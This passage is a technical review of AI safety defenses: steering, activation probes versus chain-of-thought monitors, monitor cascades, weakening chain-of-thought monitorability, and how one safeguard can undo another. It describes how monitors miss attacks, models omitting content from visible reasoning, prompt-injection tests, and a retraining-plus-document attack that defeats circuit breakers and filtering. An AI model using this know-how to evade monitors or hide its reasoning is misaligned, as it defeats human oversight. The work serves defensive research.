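They also offer a proof that training can't settle on a model whose activations and answers receive very different safety scores. The proof assumes that training can change the activations slightly without changing the model's output. But such a change could bring the scores into agreement while leaving harmful reasoning text exactly the same, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is safe.

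*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* instead applies safety training to the activations just before the reasoning starts. A text classifier supplies the safety labels, and an added linear layer learns to predict them from those activations.

### Adding steering to a safety prompt

*Self-Guard* combines the two approaches at run time, with no training. It tells the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content, both before and after the user's request. This makes the model reflect on safety in its reasoning. The researchers ran 1,000 harmful requests with and without these instructions and took the difference between the average activations, $v$. During use, software adds a multiple of $v$ while the instructions are still in place:

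$$h''=h'+\lambda v,$$

where $h'$ is the activation with the safety prompt. For Qwen3-8B, they set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The prompt alone already shifts activations on harmful requests by $v$ on average, so the total shift is about $1.5v$. Steering thus amplifies the effect of the prompt instead of adding a different kind of protection.

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. The last is an F1 score for refusals on XSTest, which rises when the model refuses more of the harmful prompts and falls when it refuses more of the harmless ones.

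| Model and safeguard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, neither | 40.8% | 44.3% | 52.0% | 0.861 |
| Safety prompt | 12.0% | 16.9% | 24.4% | 0.925 |
| Prompt and steering | 4.8% | 12.9% | 17.4% | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B, neither | 35.5% | 40.3% | 52.2% | 0.831 |
| Safety prompt | 10.5% | 10.4% | 19.2% | 0.926 |
| Prompt and steering | 5.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0.920 |
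| Qwen3-14B, neither | 38.0% | 33.1% | 47.2% | 0.871 |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 0.931 |
| Prompt and steering | 3.0% | 4.8% | 11.2% | 0.910 |

The prompt accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Steering lowered it by a further 1.5 to 7.2 percentage points, but F1 also fell for all three models. Steering presumably didn't make the models refuse fewer harmful prompts, so they must have refused more harmless ones. A more forceful prompt might have achieved the same trade-off without steering.

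*Self-Guard* did not test its steering without the safety prompt. The comparison included AlphaSteer, a different steering method, without that prompt. AlphaSteer barely reduced attack success on the two smaller models, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a math test from 92.2% to 65.8%. These results don't show how *Self-Guard*'s steering direction would perform without the prompt.

The paper's explanation is that the prompt makes a model aware of harm and steering makes it act on that awareness. In one example, a user asked for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia. With only the prompt, the model noted in its reasoning that it should not spread misinformation, then looked for a compromise and wrote the post. With steering added, it refused.

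The statistical support for this explanation is weaker. The increase in refusal probability mentioned earlier is for words associated with refusal right after a word such as "harmful". But the researchers' list of refusal words includes "so", "therefore" and "thus", which can introduce a decision to comply as easily as one to refuse.

### Steering along 20 safety directions

Li and colleagues divided safety into 20 principles, such as privacy, child safety and legal compliance, and computed a direction for each. For principle $k$, they averaged the activations associated with responses that broke it, and those associated with safer responses that the same model wrote to the same prompts. The direction $v_k$ has length 1 and points from the unsafe average to the safe one. Steering uses it only if the current activation is closer to the unsafe average:

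$$g_k=\lVert h-\mu_k^{\text{safe}}\rVert-\lVert h-\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert,\qquad h'=h+\alpha\sum_{k:\,g_k>0}v_k.$$

Suppose the safe average for one principle is (0, 0), the unsafe average is (4, 0) and the activation is (3, 0). The distances are 3 and 1, so $g_k$ = 2 and steering switches on. Li and colleagues set the strength to twice the activation's length, here 6, which moves the activation to (−3, 0), well past the safe average. This push is very large, and several principles can be active at once.

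The method applies the push once, to the last layer's output, when the model has finished reading the prompt. That output only determines the next token and isn't used in computations at later tokens. If the published description is accurate, the method can directly change only the first token of the reasoning, and all its other effects follow from that token. Changing that token could still affect refusal, because Yamaguchi and colleagues had found that the opening sentence could decide whether distilled models refused.

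The table shows how many responses two AI judges rated unsafe before and after steering. Each test set has about 2,000 prompts. The "new sources" prompts come from collections that Li and colleagues did not use to compute the directions.

| Model | Reasoning, familiar sources | Answers, familiar sources | Reasoning, new sources | Answers, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
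| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Steering can therefore protect models that reason, including on unfamiliar prompts. But the experiment can't show whether safety reasoning would add anything, because it compares only steered and unsteered models, none of which were trained in such reasoning. Li and colleagues didn't test over-refusal. On three tests of general ability, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its accuracy when steered, while MiMo kept less.

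Choosing which directions to apply seems to work better than applying all of them, although these tests used only 20 prompts per condition. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, selective steering reduced unsafe responses from 12 to 3, while applying all 20 directions to every prompt reduced them only to 11. On the 7-billion-parameter model, selective steering reduced them from 16 to 8, while applying all directions reduced them to 11. Repeating the steering over the first eight generated tokens seemed to work even better on the larger model, leaving 3 unsafe responses. However, Li and colleagues found that some outputs were repetitive or off-topic, and a judge may rate such text as safe because it contains nothing harmful.

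In MiMo, steering reduced unsafe reasoning much more than it reduced unsafe answers. Before steering, MiMo produced more unsafe chains of reasoning than unsafe answers. After steering, the judges rated 54 chains of reasoning and 161 answers unsafe on familiar sources, so at least 107 unsafe answers followed reasoning that looked safe. Steering of this kind can reduce harm overall while leaving fewer warning signs for a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

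## Do activation probes catch what readers of the reasoning miss?

The steered MiMo model gave some unsafe answers after reasoning that looked safe. A probe reads the activations instead of the text, so it might catch some of these cases. Neither probes nor text monitors change what the model computes, so they can't interfere with each other as steering and reasoning can. A probe therefore adds protection if it catches unsafe answers that the text monitor misses.

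### What a perfect monitor could gain

Extra evidence never hurts a monitor that makes ideal use of it, because the monitor can ignore whatever doesn't help. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also put a ceiling on how much the evidence can help. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning and $Y$ the property to detect, such as whether the answer is harmful. If $\delta$ is the accuracy an ideal monitor gains by seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

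$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

The mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the average amount by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows the prompt. The uncertainty between two equally likely outcomes is about 0.69 nats. If the reasoning reduces uncertainty by 0.02 nats, the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, or 20 percentage points.

The same argument applies to any added evidence, including activations $A$ given to a monitor that already has the prompt and the reasoning. The ceiling in that case is $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;A\mid X,Z)}$. The floor is still zero, so an ideal monitor with activations and text does at least as well as one with text alone.

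A probe may do no better than a reader, however. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model's activations are completely determined by its weights and the text it has read. Someone with all of that text and unlimited computing power could calculate the activations, so a probe would tell them nothing new. A probe is useful only because real readers can't do this calculation or don't see everything the model saw.

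Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is its error in predicting what the model will answer, and the elicitation error is its error in judging that answer. In the phone-tracking example, a monitor might read "I'll suggest something that works for families" and fail to predict that the answer will explain how to hide an app. Or it might predict this and wrongly judge it acceptable. A model that monitors itself has no information gap. A probe may have a smaller gap than a monitor that reads only the reasoning, since it reads the activations that produce the answer.

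A trained probe learns from a finite set of labeled examples, and a linear probe can separate examples only with a straight boundary. A trained monitor that receives both activations and text can therefore do worse than one that receives only text, although the theory rules this out for an ideal monitor.

### Predicting unsafe answers from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach made the most direct comparison between activation probes and monitors that read the reasoning in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave harmful prompts to five open reasoning models, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the models answer from that point. An automatic judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The monitors predicted the label from the prompt and the reasoning, without the answer. The probe used the last layer's activation at the end of the latest sentence.

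Their main score, F1, treats "safe" as the category to find. Suppose 25 of 100 answers are safe, and a monitor labels 30 as safe and is right about 18 of them. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times18}{30+25}\approx0.65.$$

Their second score, the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), measures how well a monitor ranks the answers across all thresholds. The table shows both scores, multiplied by 100, on StrongREJECT. ModernBERT is a small text classifier they trained on the same labels as the probe. The harm classifier is the benchmark's own judge applied to the reasoning, and its figures are the best of three versions. GPT-4.1-nano gave only labels, so it has no PR-AUC.

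| Model | GPT-4.1-nano, F1 | ModernBERT, F1 | Harm classifier, F1 | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, PR-AUC | Probe, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 52.1 | 43.6 | 51.8 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 42.9 | 30.2 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 51.6 | 42.1 | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.8 | 26.3 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.7 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

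The probe had the highest F1 on every model, but it did not always rank the answers best. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a harm classifier that scored the reasoning paragraph by paragraph ranked them better. The two ranked answers equally well on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and s1.1-14B. On two other benchmarks, which the researchers used only with s1.1-7B, the probe had the best F1 and ranking scores.

The comparison also favored the probe because it had been trained on labeled examples of each model's own behavior. GPT-4.1-nano had only instructions, and the harm classifier was used for a different task, detecting whether the reasoning itself was harmful. The researchers tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the labels, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked it. In a smaller test, they put 100 labeled examples into GPT-4.1's prompt, and it still scored below a probe trained on the same 100. How a strong text model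 would do after full training on the labels is unknown.

F1 is also an awkward measure of safety. The monitor in the example above labeled 12 of 75 unsafe answers as safe. A monitor that labeled every answer unsafe would miss none of them, yet its F1 would be 0. The published scores therefore don't show how many unsafe answers each monitor would miss at the same rate of false alarms.

Seven graduate students in computer science did no better than the text models on 60 of these predictions. Those who had first seen 100 labeled examples averaged an F1 of 0.52 and an accuracy of 76%, compared with 0.57 and 78% for those who had not. With three or four people in each group, this difference means little. If about a quarter of the 60 answers were safe, as in the full set, calling every answer unsafe would have been right about 75% of the time. The students reported that reasoning which flagged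 a request as harmful could still lead to a harmful answer.

A probe can act sooner than a check of the finished answer, which would need no prediction. On s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. The researchers suggest that about half of the reasoning is enough for a reliable prediction.

None of the five models had received safety training in how to reason, and fine-tuning on mathematics and science had weakened their refusals. In a model trained by deliberative alignment, the reasoning may match the answer more closely, which would help text monitors.

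### Do they make different mistakes?

Even a large lead in accuracy wouldn't show that a probe and a text monitor complement each other. Chan, Yong and Bach did not report which answers each monitor missed, so their results don't show how much the monitors' mistakes overlap.

Google's tests of monitors for Gemini offer some evidence that probes and text monitors make different mistakes. Besides the probes described earlier, Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 language model, as a text monitor to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Both kinds of monitor read only the user's prompts.

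| Type of prompt | Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Legitimate security questions | Flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |

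The probe did much better on known jailbreaks, and Flash did much better when the harmful purpose emerged from a story or a conversation, so they must have missed at least some different prompts. Their miss rates on short attacks were equal, but they could still have missed entirely different prompts.

Anthropic measured the overlap more directly in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, which makes the comparison fair.

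On its own, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller text classifier and nearly as few as the larger one. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, while averaging those of the two text classifiers gave only a modest gain.

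This is the best evidence that activations and text complement each other, because combining them beat using the stronger one alone at the same refusal rate. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well. The main limitation is that the text classifiers read the user's messages and the model's response, so the result may not apply to monitors that read the chain of thought. The attacks were also collected in advance rather than optimized against the combination.

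How much a probe adds depends on how good the text monitor already is. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter text model worked better than using either alone, even though the text model was worse than the probe. But adding the probe to their strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did not raise its best performance.

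A probe can make mistakes that a reader probably wouldn't. In one of the researchers' examples, the probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency".

A single monitor can also use both sources. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, gave a version of GPT-4o a passage, asked it whether the passage contained violence, and trained a probe on the activations that followed the question. This "prompted probing" beat ordinary probing, especially when there were few training examples. Features from a sparse autoencoder improved on raw activations when there was no prompt, but with a prompt, a plain probe on raw activations was the most effective method. The benefits of the prompt and the autoencoder features therefore seem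 to overlap.

### Combined monitors for agents

Gao compared text, activation and joint monitors in four settings. The monitors had to recognize high-stakes messages in the first and predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request in the second. The other two settings involved agents. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, the monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow that instruction. In ST-WebAgentBench, they had to predict whether an agent working in a web browser would fail its task.

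Gao set each threshold on separate harmless cases, aiming for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would be at most 5%. The AUROC columns show how well each monitor ranked the cases, and the detection columns show how many cases it caught at that threshold.

| Setting | AUROC: text | AUROC: activations | AUROC: both | Detected: text | Detected: activations | Detected: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
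| High-stakes messages | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Refusals | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Planted instructions | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Browser failures | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The joint monitor clearly beat text alone in the first two settings. It beat the probe alone only on high-stakes messages, where the text monitor was a simple word-based classifier. For predicting refusals, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. This better text monitor added nothing to the probe at the 5% threshold.

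Neither agent test supported combining the monitors. On planted instructions, the percentages represent one or two detections among 38 cases, so the differences between monitors mean little. Another activation monitor, which averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38. AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks all cases, whereas an alarm with few false positives depends only on the highest scores. When Gao raised the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the actual rate was 19% to 20%, which suggests that the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold.

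The browser test had too few harmless cases to set any threshold. Even a developer who uses the highest harmless score as the threshold needs $m$ independent cases with

$$0.95^m\le0.05,$$

which gives $m$ = 59. Gao had 23. Agents make this problem worse because a monitor may check the same task many times. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a $1-0.95^{10}$ = 40% chance of at least one.

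In all four settings, the text monitors read prompts or the agent's visible history. No one appears to have published a similar test of a joint monitor that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought.

### Cascades

Running a language model over every conversation is expensive, so developers often arrange monitors in a cascade. A cheap probe reads everything and passes only some cases to a slower text monitor. If the probe costs $c_p$ per exchange, the text monitor costs $c_t$ and the probe passes on a share $f$ of exchanges, the average cost is

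$$C=c_p+f\,c_t.$$

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and its text monitor costs one cent per exchange, or $10,000 a day to check everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. At that ratio, the probe costs about 50 cents a day. If the probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to the text monitor, the monitor costs $550 a day. The total is then about one eighteenth of the original bill, and nearly all of it depends on how many exchanges the probe sends to the monitor.

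In a cascade, the text monitor checks an exchange only if the probe raises an alarm, and then decides whether to block it. This lets more attacks through than running the two monitors side by side, where either can block an exchange. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks the probe misses 50 and the text monitor misses 100, including 20 that both miss. Side by side, the monitors let through only those 20. The cascade lets through every attack that either monitor misses, which is 50 + 100 − 20 = 130, more than either would miss alone. In return, the cascade blocks a harmless exchange only when both monitors wrongly flag it.

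Developers can reduce this loss by making the probe very sensitive, since a false alarm at the first stage uses a little computation but doesn't bother the user. They can also include the probe's score in the final decision. Anthropic's production system does both. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

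Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares the system with three earlier designs that used only text classifiers. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

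| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving is beyond doubt, but the improvement in security over the earlier cascade is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. The comparison on the 7,000 collected exchanges is stronger evidence that the probe improves detection.

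Kramár and colleagues at Google used a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and overlapped, so the safest conclusion is that the cascade's error roughly matched Flash's. The researchers do not say that the system deployed in Gemini includes this cascade.

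McKenzie and colleagues found similar savings with another rule, which sends a text model only the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well reading the 40% of cases chosen this way as it did reading all of them.

### As the reasoning reveals less

Researchers have long expected text monitors to lose some of their value. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues called the ability to monitor chains of thought fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked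 the properties that make this possible in AISI's pre-release model tests. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier result. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

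*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

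This trend makes probes more attractive, because a model that reasons without writing still computes activations. In principle, Gao's argument still applies, and a perfect reader could reconstruct those activations from the text. But reconstructing them requires running the model itself, and an ordinary reader misses more as the model does more work internally.

Nobody has yet shown that probes will work on models that leave important steps out of their reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach tested small models that wrote out their reasoning in coherent English, so their results provide little evidence about such models. Their training method might still work for them, because the labels came from the models' answers and not from the reasoning text. But it requires enough examples of harmful behavior, and those are still scarce for agents.

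## Can one safeguard weaken another?

Adding a monitor doesn't change the model, but training in a new safeguard changes weights that existing safeguards also depend on. Developers sometimes have to do this kind of training after release. For example, a company might release a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, and later have to make it forget someone's personal data. The new training could partly undo the refusal training.

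### Applying one defense after another

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, measured how often this happens. Their test, ConflictEval, uses six training-time defenses, two for each of three risks:

- **Safety.** DPO trains a model to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. CAT trains it to respond safely even when the training program disturbs its input vectors.
- **Privacy.** NPO makes the answers that the model should forget less probable. RMU pushes activations on that material toward a fixed random vector and keeps other activations close to their original values.
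- **Fairness.** Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotypes. Task-vector editing works out which weight changes would make the model more biased, then subtracts them.

The researchers applied these defenses two at a time, each for a different risk, to six open chat models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Counting each order separately, they tested 24 pairs per model, or 144 in total. They call a result a conflict if the second defense reduces its target risk but increases the risk that the first had reduced.

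They found 57 conflicts. In another 81 cases, the later defense reduced the earlier risk even further, and in six it made no difference.

To measure how much protection a conflict removes, let $S$ be the risk that the earlier defense targets. $M_0$ is the original model, $M_1$ the model after the earlier defense, and $M_2$ the model after both. The relative regression rate is

$$\mathrm{RRR}=\frac{S(M_2)-S(M_1)}{S(M_0)-S(M_1)}.$$

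An RRR of 0 means the earlier protection is intact, and 1 means it is gone. On Llama-3.2-1B, DPO lowered the attack success rate from 0.6535 to 0.4670, and NPO then raised it to 0.5095. The RRR is 0.0425/0.1865 = 0.228, so NPO undid about 23% of the protection. NPO also cut the privacy risk from 0.701 to 0.056, so a developer who checked only privacy would have seen a clear success.

The order of the defenses can change the result:

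| Defenses on Llama-3.2-1B | Final attack success | Final privacy risk | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 0.704 | |
| DPO, then NPO | 51.0% | 0.056 | 0.228 |
| NPO, then DPO | 25.9% | 0.073 | −0.003 |
| DPO, then RMU | 52.5% | 0.066 | 0.310 |
| RMU, then DPO | 55.5% | 0.036 | −0.058 |

Applying NPO before DPO avoided the conflict and halved the final attack success rate. Applying RMU before DPO also avoided a conflict, but the final attack success rate was slightly higher than with the reverse order. DPO lowered attack success by 19 percentage points on the original model but by only 8 after RMU. The RRR doesn't capture this loss because it measures damage to the earlier defense, not a weaker effect from the later one, so developers also need to compare the final models.

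Some of the 57 conflicts were very small. In one on Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful responses rose from about 7 to 9 out of 1,212. In 26 conflicts, the later defense undid less than a tenth of the earlier protection. Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once, so some of these small losses could be chance. The most consistent pattern was that CAT weakened an earlier fairness defense in all 12 cases, undoing 19% to 72% of its effect.

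RMU is the most similar of the six defenses to circuit breakers, because both train a model to move its activations on unwanted text away from their usual values. RMU weakened an earlier safety defense in four of 12 cases and strengthened it in the other eight. Circuit breakers may conflict with safety training less often, because circuit breakers and safety training both target harmful requests, whereas RMU was used in these cases to remove facts about fictional authors.

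ConflictEval has no pairs of defenses that target the same risk and no defense based on reasoning, so it doesn't test circuit breakers combined with deliberative alignment. Two defenses against the same risk can still conflict, as they did when researchers retrained gpt-oss-20b on STAR-1.

### Opposing changes in the activations

A later defense might weaken an earlier one by pushing activations back toward where they started. Meng and colleagues looked for this in 11 selected cases. They computed a direction for each risk, much as other researchers had done for refusal. They then measured how far the earlier defense moved each activation along that direction, $a$, and how far the later one moved it, $b$. Their measure of compatibility is

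$$\mathrm{RDC}=\frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2}.$$

Suppose the earlier defense moves two activations by −2 and −1, and the later one moves them by +1 and 0. Dividing the dot product of the two shifts by the squared length of the earlier shift gives (−2 + 0)/(4 + 1) = −0.4. A negative value means the later defense, on balance, pushes against the earlier one.

The measure was negative in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the other three. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was −1.69 for DPO followed by RMU and 0.39 for the reverse order.

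The size of the measure poorly predicted how much protection was lost. RMU had a value of −1.69, meaning it pushed activations back further than DPO had moved them, but it removed only 31% of the protection. On Gemma 2 2B, NPO removed 70% of DPO's protection with a value of only −0.05. Movement along this one direction therefore probably explains only part of the loss.

The proposed repair, CTDR, adds a penalty while the later defense is training:

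$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum \max(0,-ab)^2}{\sum a^2}.$$

With $\lambda$ = 1, the penalty in the example above is (4 + 0)/5 = 0.8. If the later defense moved the activations by −1 and 0 instead, the penalty would be zero because the two defenses would push in the same direction. The full version adds up this penalty over several layers, with more weight on those that matter most to the earlier defense.

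CTDR eliminated all six conflicts the researchers tried it on, and the later defense kept at least 97% of its benefit. For DPO followed by RMU, the RRR fell from 0.310 to −0.053. But the researchers chose these cases because they had shown a conflict in a single training run, so some might have shown a smaller conflict if the researchers had repeated the training without CTDR.

Zou and colleagues took a simpler precaution with Llama 3 by adding refusals to the examples on which circuit-breaker training should leave the model's behavior unchanged.

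### Defenses that raise other risks

A single defense can also raise risks that no earlier defense had addressed. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. They trained 18 of the defended models and used the remaining 14 as released by other researchers.

Of the 166 comparisons kept on risks that the defense did not target, the defense significantly raised the risk in 83 and lowered it in 45. The significance tests account for randomness in the models' responses but not in their training, so another training run could give a different result.

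Some increases were large. After NPO, Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 35% more harmful instructions than before. To check whether any further training would have the same effect, Meng, Cong and colleagues trained the original model on math problems for the same number of steps. Its failures to refuse fell by 6%, so further training alone doesn't explain the increase. In another case, task-vector editing raised failures to refuse by 56% and math training raised them by 20%, so ordinary training may account for about a third of that increase.

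ConflictEval appears to contradict the NPO result, because it found that NPO alone lowered the attack success rate from 65.4% to 54.2% on the same type of model. However, the studies used different prompts, and ConflictEval had first taught its models facts about fictional authors. *One Risk Down, Another Up* also counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, whereas ConflictEval counts only harmful responses. A model that answers with harmless nonsense would therefore look less safe in the first paper and safer in ConflictEval.

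Some tests can also miss a new risk. One safety defense did not change how often a Mistral model refused direct questions about private information, but researchers who tried to extract email addresses from the model's training data succeeded 60% more often than with the original model. Developers who add circuit breakers or safety reasoning should therefore test for other risks with attacks as well as direct questions.

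Meng, Cong and colleagues traced part of the problem to neurons that influenced the targeted risk and another risk in opposite directions. Freezing these neurons' weights during training offset 35% to 196% of the increase in the other risk in five selected cases. A figure above 100% means the other risk ended up lower than in the original model.

### Steering for other purposes

Developers can steer a model to change its personality or make it more truthful, without intending to affect refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such steering affects safety anyway. They computed directions for traits such as openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and applied them to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

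Steering's effect on the attack success rate for 100 harmful requests ranged from a decrease of 50 percentage points to an increase of 57. The change was usually under 15 points for plain requests and larger when the researchers added a simple jailbreak. In their most prominent example, steering Qwen 2.5 14B toward "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a jailbreak raised it to 80%.

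The effects of steering did not always match the meaning of the trait. For example, steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made models refuse more harmful requests. How closely the steering direction lined up with the refusal direction was a better predictor. Under one of the jailbreaks, it explained 85% to 91% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B.

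Suppose the refusal direction is $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and a developer adds the vector $v$ = (−5, 0) to make the model friendlier. The component of $v$ along $\hat r$ is −3, so steering lowers every activation's refusal component by 3. The developer can remove this overlap before steering:

$$v'=v-(\hat r\cdot v)\,\hat r=(-5,0)+3\,(0.6,0.8)=(-3.2,\,2.4).$$

The new vector has no component along the refusal direction.

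In the experiments, this correction removed only a small part of the effect, reducing the average change in attack success by 15% to 25% on the five larger models. For Qwen 2.5 14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed component. The overlap therefore helps identify risky steering vectors, but removing it doesn't make them safe.

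Steering vectors that protected against jailbreaks also changed how often Qwen models refused harmless requests. A vector aligned with the refusal direction made the models refuse many more of these requests, while one that opposed it made them refuse fewer.

None of the six models writes a chain of thought before answering. Earlier experiments showed that reasoning written before steering begins can counteract the steering, but no one seems to have tested this with steering meant for other purposes. A developer who adds such steering to a reasoning model would need to repeat its safety tests with the steering on.

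### Filtering training data and adding circuit breakers

Some defenses do work better together. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined circuit breakers with filtered training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents about biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, removed 8% to 9% of documents. They then added circuit breakers to some of the models and tested them all on multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology.

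Filtering keeps a model from learning the information in the first place, while circuit breakers interfere with its use. Their weaknesses therefore differ:

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breakers alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt | Partly resists | Resist better than filtering | Resist |
| Optimize changes to the activations | Partly resists | Partly resist | Resist better than either alone |
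| Put a text containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resist | Resist |
| Retrain the model on biology texts | Resists | Fail | Resist, with little gain over filtering |
| Retrain the model and supply the text | Fails | Fail | Fail |

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt, which could come from a web search. Circuit breakers could stop this, even when the prompt contained the answer. But retraining quickly disabled the circuit breakers, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models still lacked much of the knowledge that filtering had removed after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text.

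The theory of correlated failure supports pairing these two defenses, because each resists an attack that defeats the other. But an attacker who can carry out both attacks can defeat the pair by retraining the model to remove the circuit breakers and supplying the missing knowledge in a document. Retraining requires access to the weights, so this combined attack matters mainly for models that anyone can download.

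Adding another defense did not always help. O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false information about biological threats into the training data, expecting the filtered models to know even less. The false information often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess the right answers.

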